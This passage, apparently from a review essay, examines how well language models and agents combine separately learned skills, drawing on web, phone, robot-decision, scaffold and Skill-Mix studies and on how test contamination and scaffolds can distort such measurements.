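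The tasks with page changes support the same explanation. HTML-T5++ dropped only from 69.8% to 65.4% on those, but from 73.9% to 36.4% on pairs and from 53.1% to 11.7% on triples. An agent can't start with the email program if the page shows only a login form, so it has to follow the right order even if it has misread the instruction.

Agents with similar training could also react very differently to reversed wording. On the task of closing a dialog box, clicking two buttons and entering a password, the three fine-tuned agents scored between 89% and 100% with the usual wording. With the reversed wording, WebGUM scored 100%, HTML-T5 scored 69%, and HTML-T5++, which had the best overall average, scored 4%. Testing only the usual wording would not have revealed these differences.

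### What low scores go with

Across the 50 tasks, the agents' average score rose with the product baseline (R = 0.691) and fell with the length of the instruction (R = −0.579) and the depth of the page's HTML (R = −0.433). Depth is the number of levels of nested elements. The scores correlated more weakly with the length of the page's code and the number of elements on it.

Squaring the first correlation gives 0.48, so the product baseline accounts for about half of the variation between tasks. The baseline does not explain why HTML-T5++ fails one triple and completes another when it has mastered all the parts of both.

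The three correlations overlap, because adding a task to a page usually both lengthens the instruction and lowers the product. CompWoB instructions average 37.3 tokens, over four times as many as in MiniWoB, while episodes have only twice as many steps. The fine-tuned agents therefore faced much longer instructions than they had trained on. A tester could separate these causes by adding harmless text to the instruction for a single task, or by placing the task on a deeper page. If the score fell as much as it does when a second skill is added, combining skills would not be the main difficulty.

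### Practice across several software services

More recent work has moved from small web pages to tasks that involve several business applications. In *CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent might look up overdue tickets in a database, find the required response in a manual, and email the manager and the customer. An AI coding agent built the 448 simulated services, such as email, calendars and databases, which have 10,130 tools in all. Where the coding agent couldn't program a tool reliably, a language model simulates the tool's responses.

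To create a training task, a program picks five services and a random route of 7 to 12 visits that covers all of them and returns to at least one. Each visit must supply information that the next one needs, and the agent must return to a service when a step in between has made that service's earlier answer out of date. For example, an agent that checks a calendar and then books a meeting through another service may have to check the calendar again before offering another slot.

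A coding agent turns the route into a realistic request, solves the task itself to prove that it is possible, and writes checks for the final state. Five other services are available during the task as distractions. The agent being tested has to carry results from one service to the next, whereas the calls in the tool-call pilot by He and colleagues could run in parallel.

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on 3,000 successful episodes recorded from a stronger model, and then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 tasks. The reward gives more weight to requirements that few attempts meet. For example, if seven of eight attempts update a customer's record but only one sends the required notification, the notification is worth about 87% of the reward for the two requirements. An attempt that only updates the record therefore earns little.

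Training raised the model's average score on eight agent benchmarks by 9.2 points. The largest gain was on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that cross several applications. The model completed 32.3% of these tasks, up from 10.3%, and its average partial credit rose from about 42% to 73%. It therefore met most of the requirements but left about two-thirds of the tasks unfinished. Most of the average gain across the eight benchmarks came from imitating the recorded episodes, since reinforcement learning added only 1.2 points.

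In the most relevant experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on 1,000 episodes that each used one service, and another copy on 1,000 episodes that each used several.

| Test | No extra training | Single services | Combined services |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 10.3% | 12.8% | 33.3% |
| τ³-Banking (customer support for a bank) | 10.7% | 9.6% | 17.5% |

Practice on single services made little difference to either score. He and colleagues found the same pattern with data structures, but here the model acts in realistic software. This comparison has the same weakness as theirs, because it matches the number of episodes but not the amount of practice in each. An episode with at least seven linked visits probably contains many more actions than one within a single service.

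The experiment shows that practice at connecting services can carry over to other work. It doesn't measure the composition gap, which is how often the model fails to combine things it can already do, because AutomationBench doesn't score the model on each part of its tasks separately, and its tasks need not use the services from training.

More training data didn't always help. The model scored 33.3% on AutomationBench after 1,000 combined episodes and 32.7% after 3,000. On SkillsBench, which tests agents with access to written skills, it scored 45.1% after 1,000 and 40.9% after 3,000. Each episode used a different set of services, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more combinations from the effect of more episodes. There are about 147 billion ways to choose five of the 448 services, and training covered roughly one in 50 million of them.

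*CompoWorld* also gives AutomationBench scores for models without this training. GPT-5.4 completed 27.7% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 25.5% and the newer Qwen3.8-27B completed 38.5%. These models are much more capable than those in the original CompWoB study, but their scores can't be compared with CompWoB's because the tasks are far longer and nobody measured how well the models did the parts of each task alone. The scores also don't measure what the newest models can do.

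### Robot decisions with matched controls

In *One Word, Different Action*, Liu and colleagues tested skills separately and in combination under nearly the same conditions, using decisions that a robot might have to make. They recorded real arrangements of objects in front of a robot, then gave language models a text description and a list of possible choices. The models chose what the robot should do but didn't control its movements, so the study leaves out the physical difficulties that a test such as *ATOM-Bench* includes.

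The combined instructions use up to three kinds of rule: leave certain objects out, don't act on a particular object, and choose an exact number of objects. For every combination, the researchers also tested each rule alone with the same objects and possible choices. The last column of the table gives conditional success, which is the share of combinations the model solved, counting only those for which it had passed the test of each rule alone.

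| Model | Single rules | Two rules | Three rules | Conditional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5-FP8 | 99.4% | 93.6% | 100.0% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 72.0% | 33.8% | 100.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.8% | 89.0% | 61.3% | 61.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87.8% | 94.8% | 33.8% | 92.9% |

The last column tests combining more directly than the first three, because it counts only combinations whose parts the model had solved alone. Qwen and OLMo did poorly on three rules overall, but Qwen solved every combination that qualified, so its failures always came with a failure on at least one part. OLMo solved 92.9% of the combinations that qualified, which means that something like half or more of its failures on three rules must also have involved a rule it got wrong alone. Mistral did well on single rules but still failed 39% of the combinations that qualified, which is better evidence of trouble with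 combining.

Oddly, GLM's conditional success is lower than its scores on both two and three rules. This is probably because the benchmark groups its questions into families of four related instructions, and a family may count as solved in the last column only if the model gets all four right. One mistake then fails the whole family in that column, but only a quarter of it in the others.

Some of the combined instructions may not require the model to combine skills. One example tells the model to inspect exactly two objects, names them, and adds that it should exclude a third. A model that ignored the exclusion would still choose the right two. But an instruction to inspect everything except object 2, and not to inspect object 3, requires both rules. Qwen scored 100% on combinations of an exclusion and an exact number, like the first example, and 5% on combinations like the second. As with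 the digit operations in *When Skills Fail to Compose*, testers should drop combinations that a model can solve while ignoring one of the parts.

The examples with three rules also name the correct object, so a model can find it without the two prohibitions. If the other three-rule cases are similar, the low scores of Qwen and OLMo may mean that extra prohibitions confuse them. That would be a fault in a robot, but a different one from being unable to apply three rules at once.

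### Missing skills that look like failures to combine

A model may fail a test of combining skills because the task requires a skill it never learned. Suppose a tester trains a robot-control model on several separate skills and then gives it a task that seems to need only those skills. The model fails all ten runs, while a more general agent succeeds in all ten. But the task also includes a placement, a particular way of putting an object down, that was missing from the model's training, so the failures may not show that the model can't combine the skills it has.

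If the model can't do the placement at all, its solo rate for that part is zero, so the product baseline for the whole task is also zero, however well the model does everything else. The tester should therefore expect a score of zero, which gives no information about how well the model combines skills. The general agent's success shows that the task is possible, but doesn't show that the general agent is better at combining skills, because it may succeed only because it can do the placement.

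The tester could find out by running the placement alone, starting from the position where the earlier skills leave the robot. If the model fails, the tester can train it on the placement and repeat the composite task. The test shows a problem with combining skills only if the model then succeeds at every part alone but still fails the whole task.

This fault is easy to overlook when the missing part resembles something in training. A developer who treats "put the object down" as one skill could wrongly assume the model had learned every kind of placement. Testing the exact placement on its own would reveal the mistake.

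## Experiments that change the software around the model

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed what a model practised and kept the software around it, the scaffold, the same. They can also keep the model the same and change the scaffold. If an agent fails a composite task when it gets the whole instruction, but succeeds when the scaffold gives it one part at a time, then the model had the skills it needed but had trouble combining them.

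### One score for a model and its scaffold

*MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares scaffolds on medical tasks, defines an agent as one model paired with one scaffold, because the scaffold controls what the model sees and when an episode ends. The same model can score quite differently with a different scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own.

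Researchers disagree about how much the software around a model, or scaffold, matters in general. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models with three scaffolds on 100 coding tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. The models' ranking also changed with the scaffold, although half of the reversals the researchers count involve a difference of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

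Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three widely used scaffolds and reran each model-scaffold pair with nothing changed. No scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. But OpenCode, one of the three scaffolds, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in results and the model explained 2.7%, but one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

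The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models with similar scores and compared a deliberately bare scaffold with one that adds retries, checks and rollbacks, whereas Liu and Han compared finished products. None of these studies was designed to test how agents combine skills. Swapping scaffolds shows whether the model or the scaffold combines the skills only if the swap shifts that work from one to the other.

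### Phone tasks with and without a ready-made plan

Guo, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System*, made that kind of change. Their benchmark, UI-NEXUS, has 100 templates for tasks on Android phones, which take about 14 steps on average when done efficiently. The tasks are of three kinds:

- **Simple concatenation** joins subtasks that don't depend on each other, such as starting navigation in a map app and then changing the phone's sound setting.
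- **Context transition** requires the agent to pass information on. It might have to look up an address in one app and send it from another.
- **Deep dive** also requires reasoning between subtasks, such as reading an invitation, checking the calendar for conflicts and replying accordingly.

For tasks of the first two kinds, the researchers wrote out the atomic steps by hand, gave them to the agent separately, and supplied any information a later step needed. The first three agents in the table use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the last two are 7-billion-parameter models trained to operate screens.

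| Agent | Independent subtasks, whole instruction | Independent subtasks, separate steps | Information passed on, whole instruction | Information passed on, separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 55% | 70% | 60% | 93% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 40% | 45% | 27% | 47% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 35% | 45% | 27% | 47% |
| OS-Atlas | 5% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| UI-TARS | 10% | 45% | 13% | 80% |

UI-TARS gained the most, rising from 11% to 60% across both kinds of task, so it could do many of the subtasks but couldn't manage them together on its own. OS-Atlas failed nearly everything either way. It often didn't notice that it had finished a subtask, which is a fault in the individual skill. As in the two-call test of learned prompt blocks, something other than the tested model chose each skill and passed on the result, so the gains on context-transition tasks may come from the better memory as much as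 from the plan.

Guo and colleagues then built a scheduler, AGENT-NEXUS, to replace the person. GPT-4o splits the request into subtasks and gives the phone agent one at a time. It does any reasoning itself, saves the result of each subtask and revises the plan before the next. The researchers measured how much of the gap this closes:

gap recovered = (score with scheduler − score with whole instruction) / (score with hand-made steps − score with whole instruction)

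For M3A, this is (77 − 57) / (80 − 57), or about 87%, which they report as 88% from unrounded scores. For UI-TARS, they report 76%, based on an overall score of 49% with the scheduler. But they also report scores of 50% and 73% on the two kinds of task, which would average about 60% and close the gap completely, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

The measure is also unstable on a small test. The percentages are consistent with a set of 35 tasks, in which case M3A's gap was eight tasks and the scheduler recovered seven. One more success or failure would have changed the result by 12.5 points.

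On all 50 tasks that use the phone's utility apps, including deep dives, the scheduler raised M3A's success rate from 50% to 74% and UI-TARS's from 6% to 46%. M3A already used GPT-4o, so it improved because the scaffold organised the same model's work differently. UI-TARS improved because a much stronger model did the combining for it. The scheduler raised the cost of each step by 8% for M3A and by a factor of 2.5 for UI-TARS.

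In the recorded failures, some agents stopped a subtask early and switched back and forth between two apps without finishing in either ("under-execution"). Others forgot part of the request ("attention drift"), mixed up what they had to do in which app ("context confusion") or couldn't get from one app to the next. A scheduler helps with the first three because an agent that sees only one subtask has fewer chances to make those mistakes. It helps less with "over-execution", such as switching Bluetooth on and then off again, or with collecting information from only the first page of a document. Guo and colleagues attribute a large share of failures to not knowing how to operate a particular app.

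### Turning an unfamiliar task into familiar calls

An ordinary scaffold adds each action and result to the prompt, so the prompt looks less and less like anything in training as the episode goes on, even if the next step is easy. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) propose that a scaffold can split an unfamiliar task so that every call to the model is familiar. They call this property "locally in-distribution". Here, "familiar" means that the model can answer the prompt reliably, whether or not the prompt occurred in training.

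Their main example is the Recursive Language Model (RLM), a scaffold that stores a long input as a Python variable outside the prompt. A root model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends them to fresh model calls ("sub-calls") and collects the answers. In one task, the model must decide which of two categories is more common in a list of questions. On a training list of 787 questions, the root had sub-calls label the questions in batches of 20, then counted the labels. On a test list of 6,374 questions, it wrote much the same program, and the number of sub-calls rose from 41 to 321.

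A scaffold like this is meant to prevent the unfamiliar situations that, in He and colleagues' theory, can cause failures on composite tasks. It works only if the root splits the new task suitably and the sub-calls do their parts correctly.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with RL on short versions of six tasks that involve long texts. They tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer, and on three tasks with different content: classifying spam, finding related maths problems and finding errors in chat transcripts. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

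| Scaffold | Longer tasks, before training | Longer tasks, after | New content, before training | New content, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole text in the prompt) | 20 | 24 | 19 | 22 |
| Pi (files, a terminal and helper agents) | 14 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Code without sub-calls | 11 | 39 | 18 | 8 |
| RLM | 22 | 68 | 18 | 35 |

Which part of the software combined the skills depended on the task. The same short program can follow links in a graph however long the input is, so code without sub-calls scored 84 and the RLM 98. Counting categories requires reading each question, and code without sub-calls scored zero on that task, compared with 60 for the RLM. Having helpers available wasn't enough, since Pi had them too and did badly. It had learned methods that work only on short inputs, such as writing out long lists by hand. Pi was also limited to 100 helper calls on four of the six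 tasks, so the comparison isn't entirely even.

Most of this evidence is about handling longer inputs. A longer list requires more of the same operation, in the same arrangement. The tests with new content are a little closer to recombination, but they mostly apply a familiar plan to new material, much as COGS puts a known word into a known template. The spam test also made the input four times longer. None of these tests combines two skills that the model had learned separately.

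Transfer to less similar tasks was weak. On eight harder benchmarks, the same RL training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's average in the RLM from 15.3 to 22.3, slightly below the 22.6 that the untrained model scored without a scaffold. The average for a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, rose from 46.1 to 48.5.

The experiment that came closest to testing new combinations used RLM-27B, a version of Qwen3.8-27B that the researchers had fine-tuned to use the scaffold. They picked 87 tasks that the model solved 97.5% of the time when given separately, and put them in random chains of four. The model received the next task in a chain only if it solved the current one within two attempts.

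If chaining added no difficulty, the model should complete about 0.975⁴ = 90% of the chains, or more because of the second attempts. The 90% may be slightly high, because the researchers chose tasks that the model had already done well on. The model completed 55.2%. The researchers then trained it to solve one task and hand the rest of the chain to a fresh copy of the scaffold, which raised the score to 77.5%. Telling the model to do this, without the training, lowered the score to 47.2%.

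The handover training used chains of simple invented tasks, so the model practised chaining, but not with the real tasks. This resembles the transfer that Yuan and colleagues found with string functions. But the tasks in a chain were unrelated, and each answer only unlocked the next question. The result therefore shows that a fresh start helps a model use skills one after another, but not that the model can use the output of one skill in the next.

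### Saving sequences of tool calls

The scaffolds in the systems above split a task into smaller parts, whereas *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) lets agents combine tool calls into larger units. When an agent finds a sequence that works, it can save it as a short program and run it on other inputs. The 126 tasks encourage this reuse by requiring the same work for three to five items, such as fetching and analysing data on several code repositories.

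Saving skills greatly reduced the agents' token use and made them somewhat more successful. GPT-5.2 solved 114 tasks instead of 109 and used 79% fewer tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 121 instead of 119 and used 71% fewer. Some weaker models improved more, such as GLM-4.7, which went from 91 to 108, but Kimi-K2-Thinking gained only one task. Chen and colleagues averaged the token counts only over tasks that an agent solved both with and without saved skills, so these percentages exclude tokens used on failed attempts.

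The skills also worked on harder tasks and with different models. Gemini 3 Pro solved 19 of 21 hard tasks when given skills it had saved on easy tasks from the same families, compared with 16 without them. In a small test on eight hard tasks, four different models succeeded every time with skills that Claude had written. Skills written by another model, MiniMax-M2.1, sometimes increased token use.

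When the researchers let saved skills call other skills, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%. Claude's stayed at 96%, but it used over 50% more tokens. The individual skills ran without an error 95–99% of the time, so this is a composition gap in the agents' own code. In one case, a skill that looked up dog breeds returned empty fields for a rare breed. This crashed the skill that used its output, and the whole task of compiling an encyclopedia failed.

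*SkillCraft* mainly tests reuse, because a saved skill usually does the same job again on another item. It doesn't score agents on each tool or skill alone and then on unseen combinations, so its success rates are weak evidence of how well agents recombine what they know.

### Whether the scaffold's help should count

People who use an agent get the model and the scaffold together, so if the scaffold divides their requests correctly, they can rely on that as much as on anything the model learned. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this argument for deployed agents, but say that a test that ranks models has to isolate what the model contributes.

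A stronger objection applies to tests of combining skills, because the scaffold can remove the need to combine them. For example, a scaffold could split every CompWoB instruction at the words "and then" and open each part on a separate page. The agent would face a series of single-skill tests. A score of 100% would be good news for anyone whose requests look like that, but the test would no longer measure whether the model can combine skills.

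*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a scaffold that did too much. When the scaffold carried out every critical step, all the models scored the same. Their scores differed when they had to do everything themselves, but this wasn't a clean test either, because a weak model could score zero through either a bad decision or a clerical mistake in copying out records. An intermediate version separated the two causes by leaving the model only the decision.

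I think how to interpret these results depends mostly on where the task's steps came from. The steps in UI-NEXUS were written by hand for its particular tasks, so the scores with them are an upper limit that no deployed system has reached. AGENT-NEXUS makes its own plan when a request arrives, so its 74% shows what the combined system can actually do. The agents in *SkillCraft* write their own skills, so the model does most of the combining.

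RLM-27B is harder to classify because it plans for itself but learned to do so from synthetic tasks that a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, designed after seeing separate examples from the same benchmarks. Its average score on those benchmarks rose from 46.1 to 58.5, which partly reflects plans that Claude had worked out in advance.

An evaluator can let readers judge both the system and the model by reporting the following:

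- **The same model's score under each arrangement.** These are the whole instruction in an ordinary scaffold, the scaffold's own decomposition and, if possible, hand-made steps.
- **The source of the decomposition.** It could be a person, a fixed rule, the same model or a stronger one. The report should also state whether that source had seen the test tasks or similar ones.
- **All calls and tokens.** The totals should include planning, sub-calls and failed attempts. *MedicalHarness* counts such extra calls towards each episode's budget. Costs per step, as in UI-NEXUS, don't show what a whole task costs.
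- **The scaffold's settings.** Prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules can all change the score.

It would also help to give the ordinary scaffold as many tokens as the one that splits the task, for example by letting it check its work and try again. If it then did as well, the other scaffold's gain would have come from extra computation.

Each arrangement also needs repeated runs and enough tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a difference of about 12 points between two scaffolds only half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

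## Tests of released models whose training data are unknown

Furuta and colleagues knew that their fine-tuned agents had never trained on the combined tasks in CompWoB, but they couldn't know this about GPT-4. Developers rarely publish a general model's training data, so a released model that completes a combined task may have been trained on that combination.

A low score is easier to interpret than a high one, because earlier exposure to the test combinations should only have helped. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) reports tests of pretrained models that may already have seen some of the test combinations. The models still did worse on those combinations than on a random split of the data, so any exposure had not been enough to close the gap. A high score is evidence that a model can combine skills only if there is other evidence that the combination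 was new to it.

### More combinations than a training set can hold

One approach draws from so many combinations that no training set could contain them all. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) lists 101 well-known language skills and 100 topics, picks *k* skills and a topic at random, and asks for a passage of at most *k* − 1 sentences.

One prompt asked for a passage about duelling that shows self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote about a duellist whose victory is as certain as an object falling to the ground, who is nimble like most renowned duellists, and who could lose only because of uneven ground. Its first version was one sentence too long. The researchers tried some four-skill prompts themselves and needed more than seven minutes on average.

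The table shows how often GPT-4 earned full marks in at least one of three attempts, first under the original rules and then under stricter ones.

| Rules | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| No credit for a skill that the passage names | 91% | 63% | 45% | 24% | 19% |
| The same, without the 17 most common skills | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

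Under the original rules, GPT-3.5's score fell from 53% on pairs of skills to 8% on sets of four, and LLaMA-2-70B's fell from 28% to zero. Yu and colleagues published no scores for single skills, so we can't calculate a composition gap from these figures. They were more interested in whether GPT-4's successes included combinations absent from its training data.

To find out, they estimated how many training passages could match each prompt. They used RedPajama, an open dataset of the kind used to train language models, which contains at most 50 billion sentences. From samples that GPT-4 had labelled, they estimated that, on average, at most 0.22% of passages are about a given topic and at most 1.44% show a given skill.

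A topic such as sewing would then have at most 50 billion × 0.0022 = 110 million passages. Each skill in the prompt reduces the number further:

| Skills required | Matching passages per combination, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 million |
| 2 | 22,800 |
| 3 | 328 |
| 4 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.001 |

With five skills, at most 7% of combinations can appear in the training data, while GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, over 40% of its successes were on new combinations. With six skills, at most 0.1% of combinations can appear in the training data and GPT-4 earned full marks on 8%, so nearly all of its successes were on new combinations. This argument does not work for four skills or fewer, because the average combination could occur several times in the training data.

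### How far the counting argument can be trusted

The result for five skills is uncertain. Yu and colleagues seem to have calculated the 12% after dropping combinations that contain a common skill from their original 100. That would leave about 39 combinations, so 12% would be about five successes. The 95% interval would then run from roughly 5% to 25%, so the true rate could be below the 7% limit.

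The limit also depends on the length of the passages. The researchers measured how often skills occur in three-sentence passages, but an answer with five skills can be four sentences long. If each skill is a third more common in these longer passages, the limit rises from 7% to 29%, well above GPT-4's score. The same adjustment for six skills and five sentences gives a limit of 2%. The evidence for new combinations therefore depends mainly on the six-skill result, which may represent only two or three successes.

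The calculation also assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Uneven skill frequencies would only lower the total number of matches, but skills may also cluster, which could raise it. A debate transcript, for example, might contain several fallacies and figures of speech in a few lines. If five-skill combinations were 1.8 times as common as calculated, all of GPT-4's successes with five skills could be combinations it had seen in training. For six skills, the combinations would have to be about 80 times as common. A training set larger than RedPajama would also raise the number of matches, and GPT-4's training set is secret.

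A new combination can also differ only slightly from combinations the model has already seen. By the same estimates, GPT-4 could have seen any four of the five skills together on the same topic several times. It might then have only added a fifth skill to a familiar group of four.

The scores also depend on the grader. GPT-4's score on five skills was 36% when GPT-4 graded the passages and 63% when LLaMA-2-70B did. LLaMA-2-70B's score on pairs of skills was 28% with GPT-4 as the grader and 90% when it graded itself. Using human graders would not easily solve this problem, because five language researchers who graded the same five passages differed from one another about as much as GPT-4 differed from their average.

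Skills on the list can overlap, which makes some combinations easier than others. Modus ponens and the statistical syllogism both apply a general statement to a particular case, so one argument could partly satisfy both. Yu and colleagues removed skills that appear in almost any text, but a random set can still contain two close relatives. *STaD* (2026), a method for finding gaps in how models combine reasoning skills, checks for this by measuring how similar the skills on a list are. Some lists of 40 skills had a noticeable number of near-duplicates, which was one reason for choosing a list of 20.

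These scores are from 2023, and later work with Skill-Mix has mostly used small models. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on Skill-Mix texts, and Berthon and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the ten skills that Yu and colleagues had made public. Neither study shows how many skills a leading model can combine now. A new test would also need new skills. Yu and colleagues kept 90% of their list secret so that developers couldn't train for the test, but Zhao and colleagues later published a detailed list.

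### Why larger models might combine more skills

Skill-Mix grew out of the theory in Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), which assumes that understanding any passage takes a randomly drawn set of skills. For example, a passage might report that councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To tell who feared violence, a reader must be able to resolve pronouns and know something about councils and protests.

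In the theory, a model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about passages that need the skill. Its competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on passages that need both. Arora and Goyal then ask what happens when a developer makes the model and its training data ten times larger. Experiments on scaling suggest that this roughly halves the model's avoidable prediction error. The argument goes as follows:

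1. Suppose the smaller model makes mistakes on 10% of passages and the larger one on 5%.
2. Join the passages in random pairs. The larger model makes a mistake in at most 10% of the joined passages.
3. If each passage needs four random skills, a joined passage needs eight, which can be treated as four random pairs of skills.
4. The larger model now stands to pairs of skills as the smaller one stood to single skills, so any guarantee about the smaller model's single skills also holds for the larger model's pairs.

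The guarantee holds because each passage needs a random set of skills, so a small share of failed passages can't include most of the passages for very many skills. A typical guarantee would be that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most 16%. Another tenfold increase in scale would extend the same guarantee to groups of four skills.

There are far more groups of four skills than passages in any training set, so a model that is competent at even a tenth of these groups must be competent at some it never saw. But the training text is full of other combinations, so the theory is about training on some combinations and gives no support to training on separate skills. It also concerns the average over all combinations in text like the training text, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a particular combination will work. And it is about understanding passages, whereas Skill-Mix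 tests writing them.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the theory does not specify what the basic skills are or how they combine. Results from Skill-Mix only partly support the theory. Three LLaMA-2 models of increasing size earned full marks on 5%, 22% and 28% of skill pairs, as the theory would suggest, but on 0%, 5% and 2% of triples.

### Supposedly new words

COGS keeps certain words out of certain grammatical roles in training, so that "hedgehog", for example, appears as an object only in the test. This works for a network trained from scratch, but a pretrained model's training data almost certainly include sentences in which somebody sees a hedgehog.

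In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that pretraining improved results on both SCAN and COGS. In 2022, other researchers repeated the COGS experiment with T5, a pretrained model, and replaced the controlled words. In one version, they used invented strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that none appeared in T5's pretraining data. In another, they added new tokens to the model's vocabulary. T5's overall score fell from 83% to 64–69% with the strings, and to 32% at best with the tokens. The researchers concluded that earlier results had substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalise.

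The researchers also tested the controlled words in the roles T5 had seen during fine-tuning, and the results help explain the drop. The table leaves out sentences with new structures.

| Controlled words | Score in new roles | Score in familiar roles |
|---|---|---|
| English words | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New tokens with random starting values | 37% | 79% |

With invented strings, T5 did no worse in new roles than in familiar ones, so the drop in performance could come entirely from difficulty with strange spellings. With new tokens, T5 handled familiar roles about as well as before but failed in most of the new ones, which is better evidence of trouble with recombining.

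But new tokens may be unfair to a pretrained model. With new tokens, a smaller version of T5 scored 75% overall without pretraining and 28% after full pretraining. Pretraining may make a model depend on words having certain kinds of internal values, and the random values of new tokens don't fit. The true overestimate is hard to state as a single number because the estimates were 14–19 points with one replacement and 51 with the other.

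When Sun and colleagues replaced words, performance likewise dropped only for the pretrained models. But exposure to the words can't explain the whole benefit of pretraining. Orhan also tested models pretrained only on other languages or only on computer code. These improved on the English benchmarks too, although they had seen few if any English sentences containing test words such as "hedgehog".

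### Other ways to make a task new

A later method changes less of the model. In *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024), researchers add an invented verb such as "pilked" and train only the numbers that represent it. They might use "I pilked you a present" in training, then test whether the model assigns a high probability to "I pilked a present to you". Yuan and colleagues did something similar for procedures by giving their string functions meaningless names.

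Invented names make the parts new to the model, but the ways of combining them may still be familiar from training. For example, a model that has never seen the verb "pilked" has still seen thousands of other verbs in both kinds of sentence. A good score therefore shows that the model can put a new part into a familiar arrangement.

Testers can also write new tasks. In *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024), a language model wrote questions that each required two different mathematical skills, and human experts helped improve them. Models' success rates on these questions were close to the square of their success rates on MATH, an older benchmark. For example, a model that solved half of MATH would solve about a quarter of the new questions.

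The product baseline predicts this if a MATH question needs one skill and a new question needs two. Combining the skills would then add no difficulty of its own. But some MATH questions may already need several skills, and if a model has seen MATH's answers, its MATH score would be inflated, and squaring it would make the baseline too high. Testing each skill alone with new questions would give a better baseline.

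*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) provides such solo scores for a different task, following several formatting instructions. GPT-4o succeeded 73% of the time when told how many sentences to write, 87% for the number of paragraphs and 88% for bullet points, so its product baseline for all three is 56%. For adding a title, using quotation marks and avoiding commas, the baseline is 100%. Knowing only the number of instructions in a prompt is therefore not enough to determine its baseline.

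### Leaked answers and leaked combinations

Even a carefully designed test can end up in a later model's training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how much this raises scores. They trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch and added 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test and its solutions to the training data.

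Up to ten copies made little difference to scores. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply, and larger models gained more from the same number. But the models had only memorised the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the models solved at most 0.04% of them, however many copies they had seen.

The models also reproduced memorised answers less reliably when the researchers made them choose words more randomly, and scores at high levels of contamination fell by a factor of up to 40. The drop was larger for long solutions than for short ones. Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect of contamination. These models were so small that they could solve almost no MATH problems without contamination, so the study can't show whether a more capable model would learn something useful from leaked solutions.

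Rewording and renumbering test items can reveal leaked answers, but not leaked combinations of skills. Suppose a model has read the solution to one test item, in which the agent ticks "apples" and enters the password "x7Q". Changing the names and the password makes that memory useless. But if the model has seen thousands of pages where a user ticks boxes, enters a password and closes a dialog box, none of them from the test, it has learned the sequence, and changing the details won't remove that advantage.

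Practice on a combination isn't a problem for someone who uses the agent, since the agent can do the task, but it may do worse on combinations it hasn't practised. Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, measured this difference in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They made a dataset for which they knew which pairings of features the model had seen in training. Accuracy fell steadily from fully familiar pairings to fully new ones.

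They then examined three existing benchmarks. They couldn't search all of the training data, so they estimated familiarity from overlap with COCO, a public collection of captioned pictures. Agent testers could do the same with public recordings of web tasks and report separate scores for combinations that are common, rare or absent in those recordings. A combination absent from the recordings may still be in the training data, but a large difference between the groups' scores would be a reason to distrust the average.

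### Components of a dangerous capability

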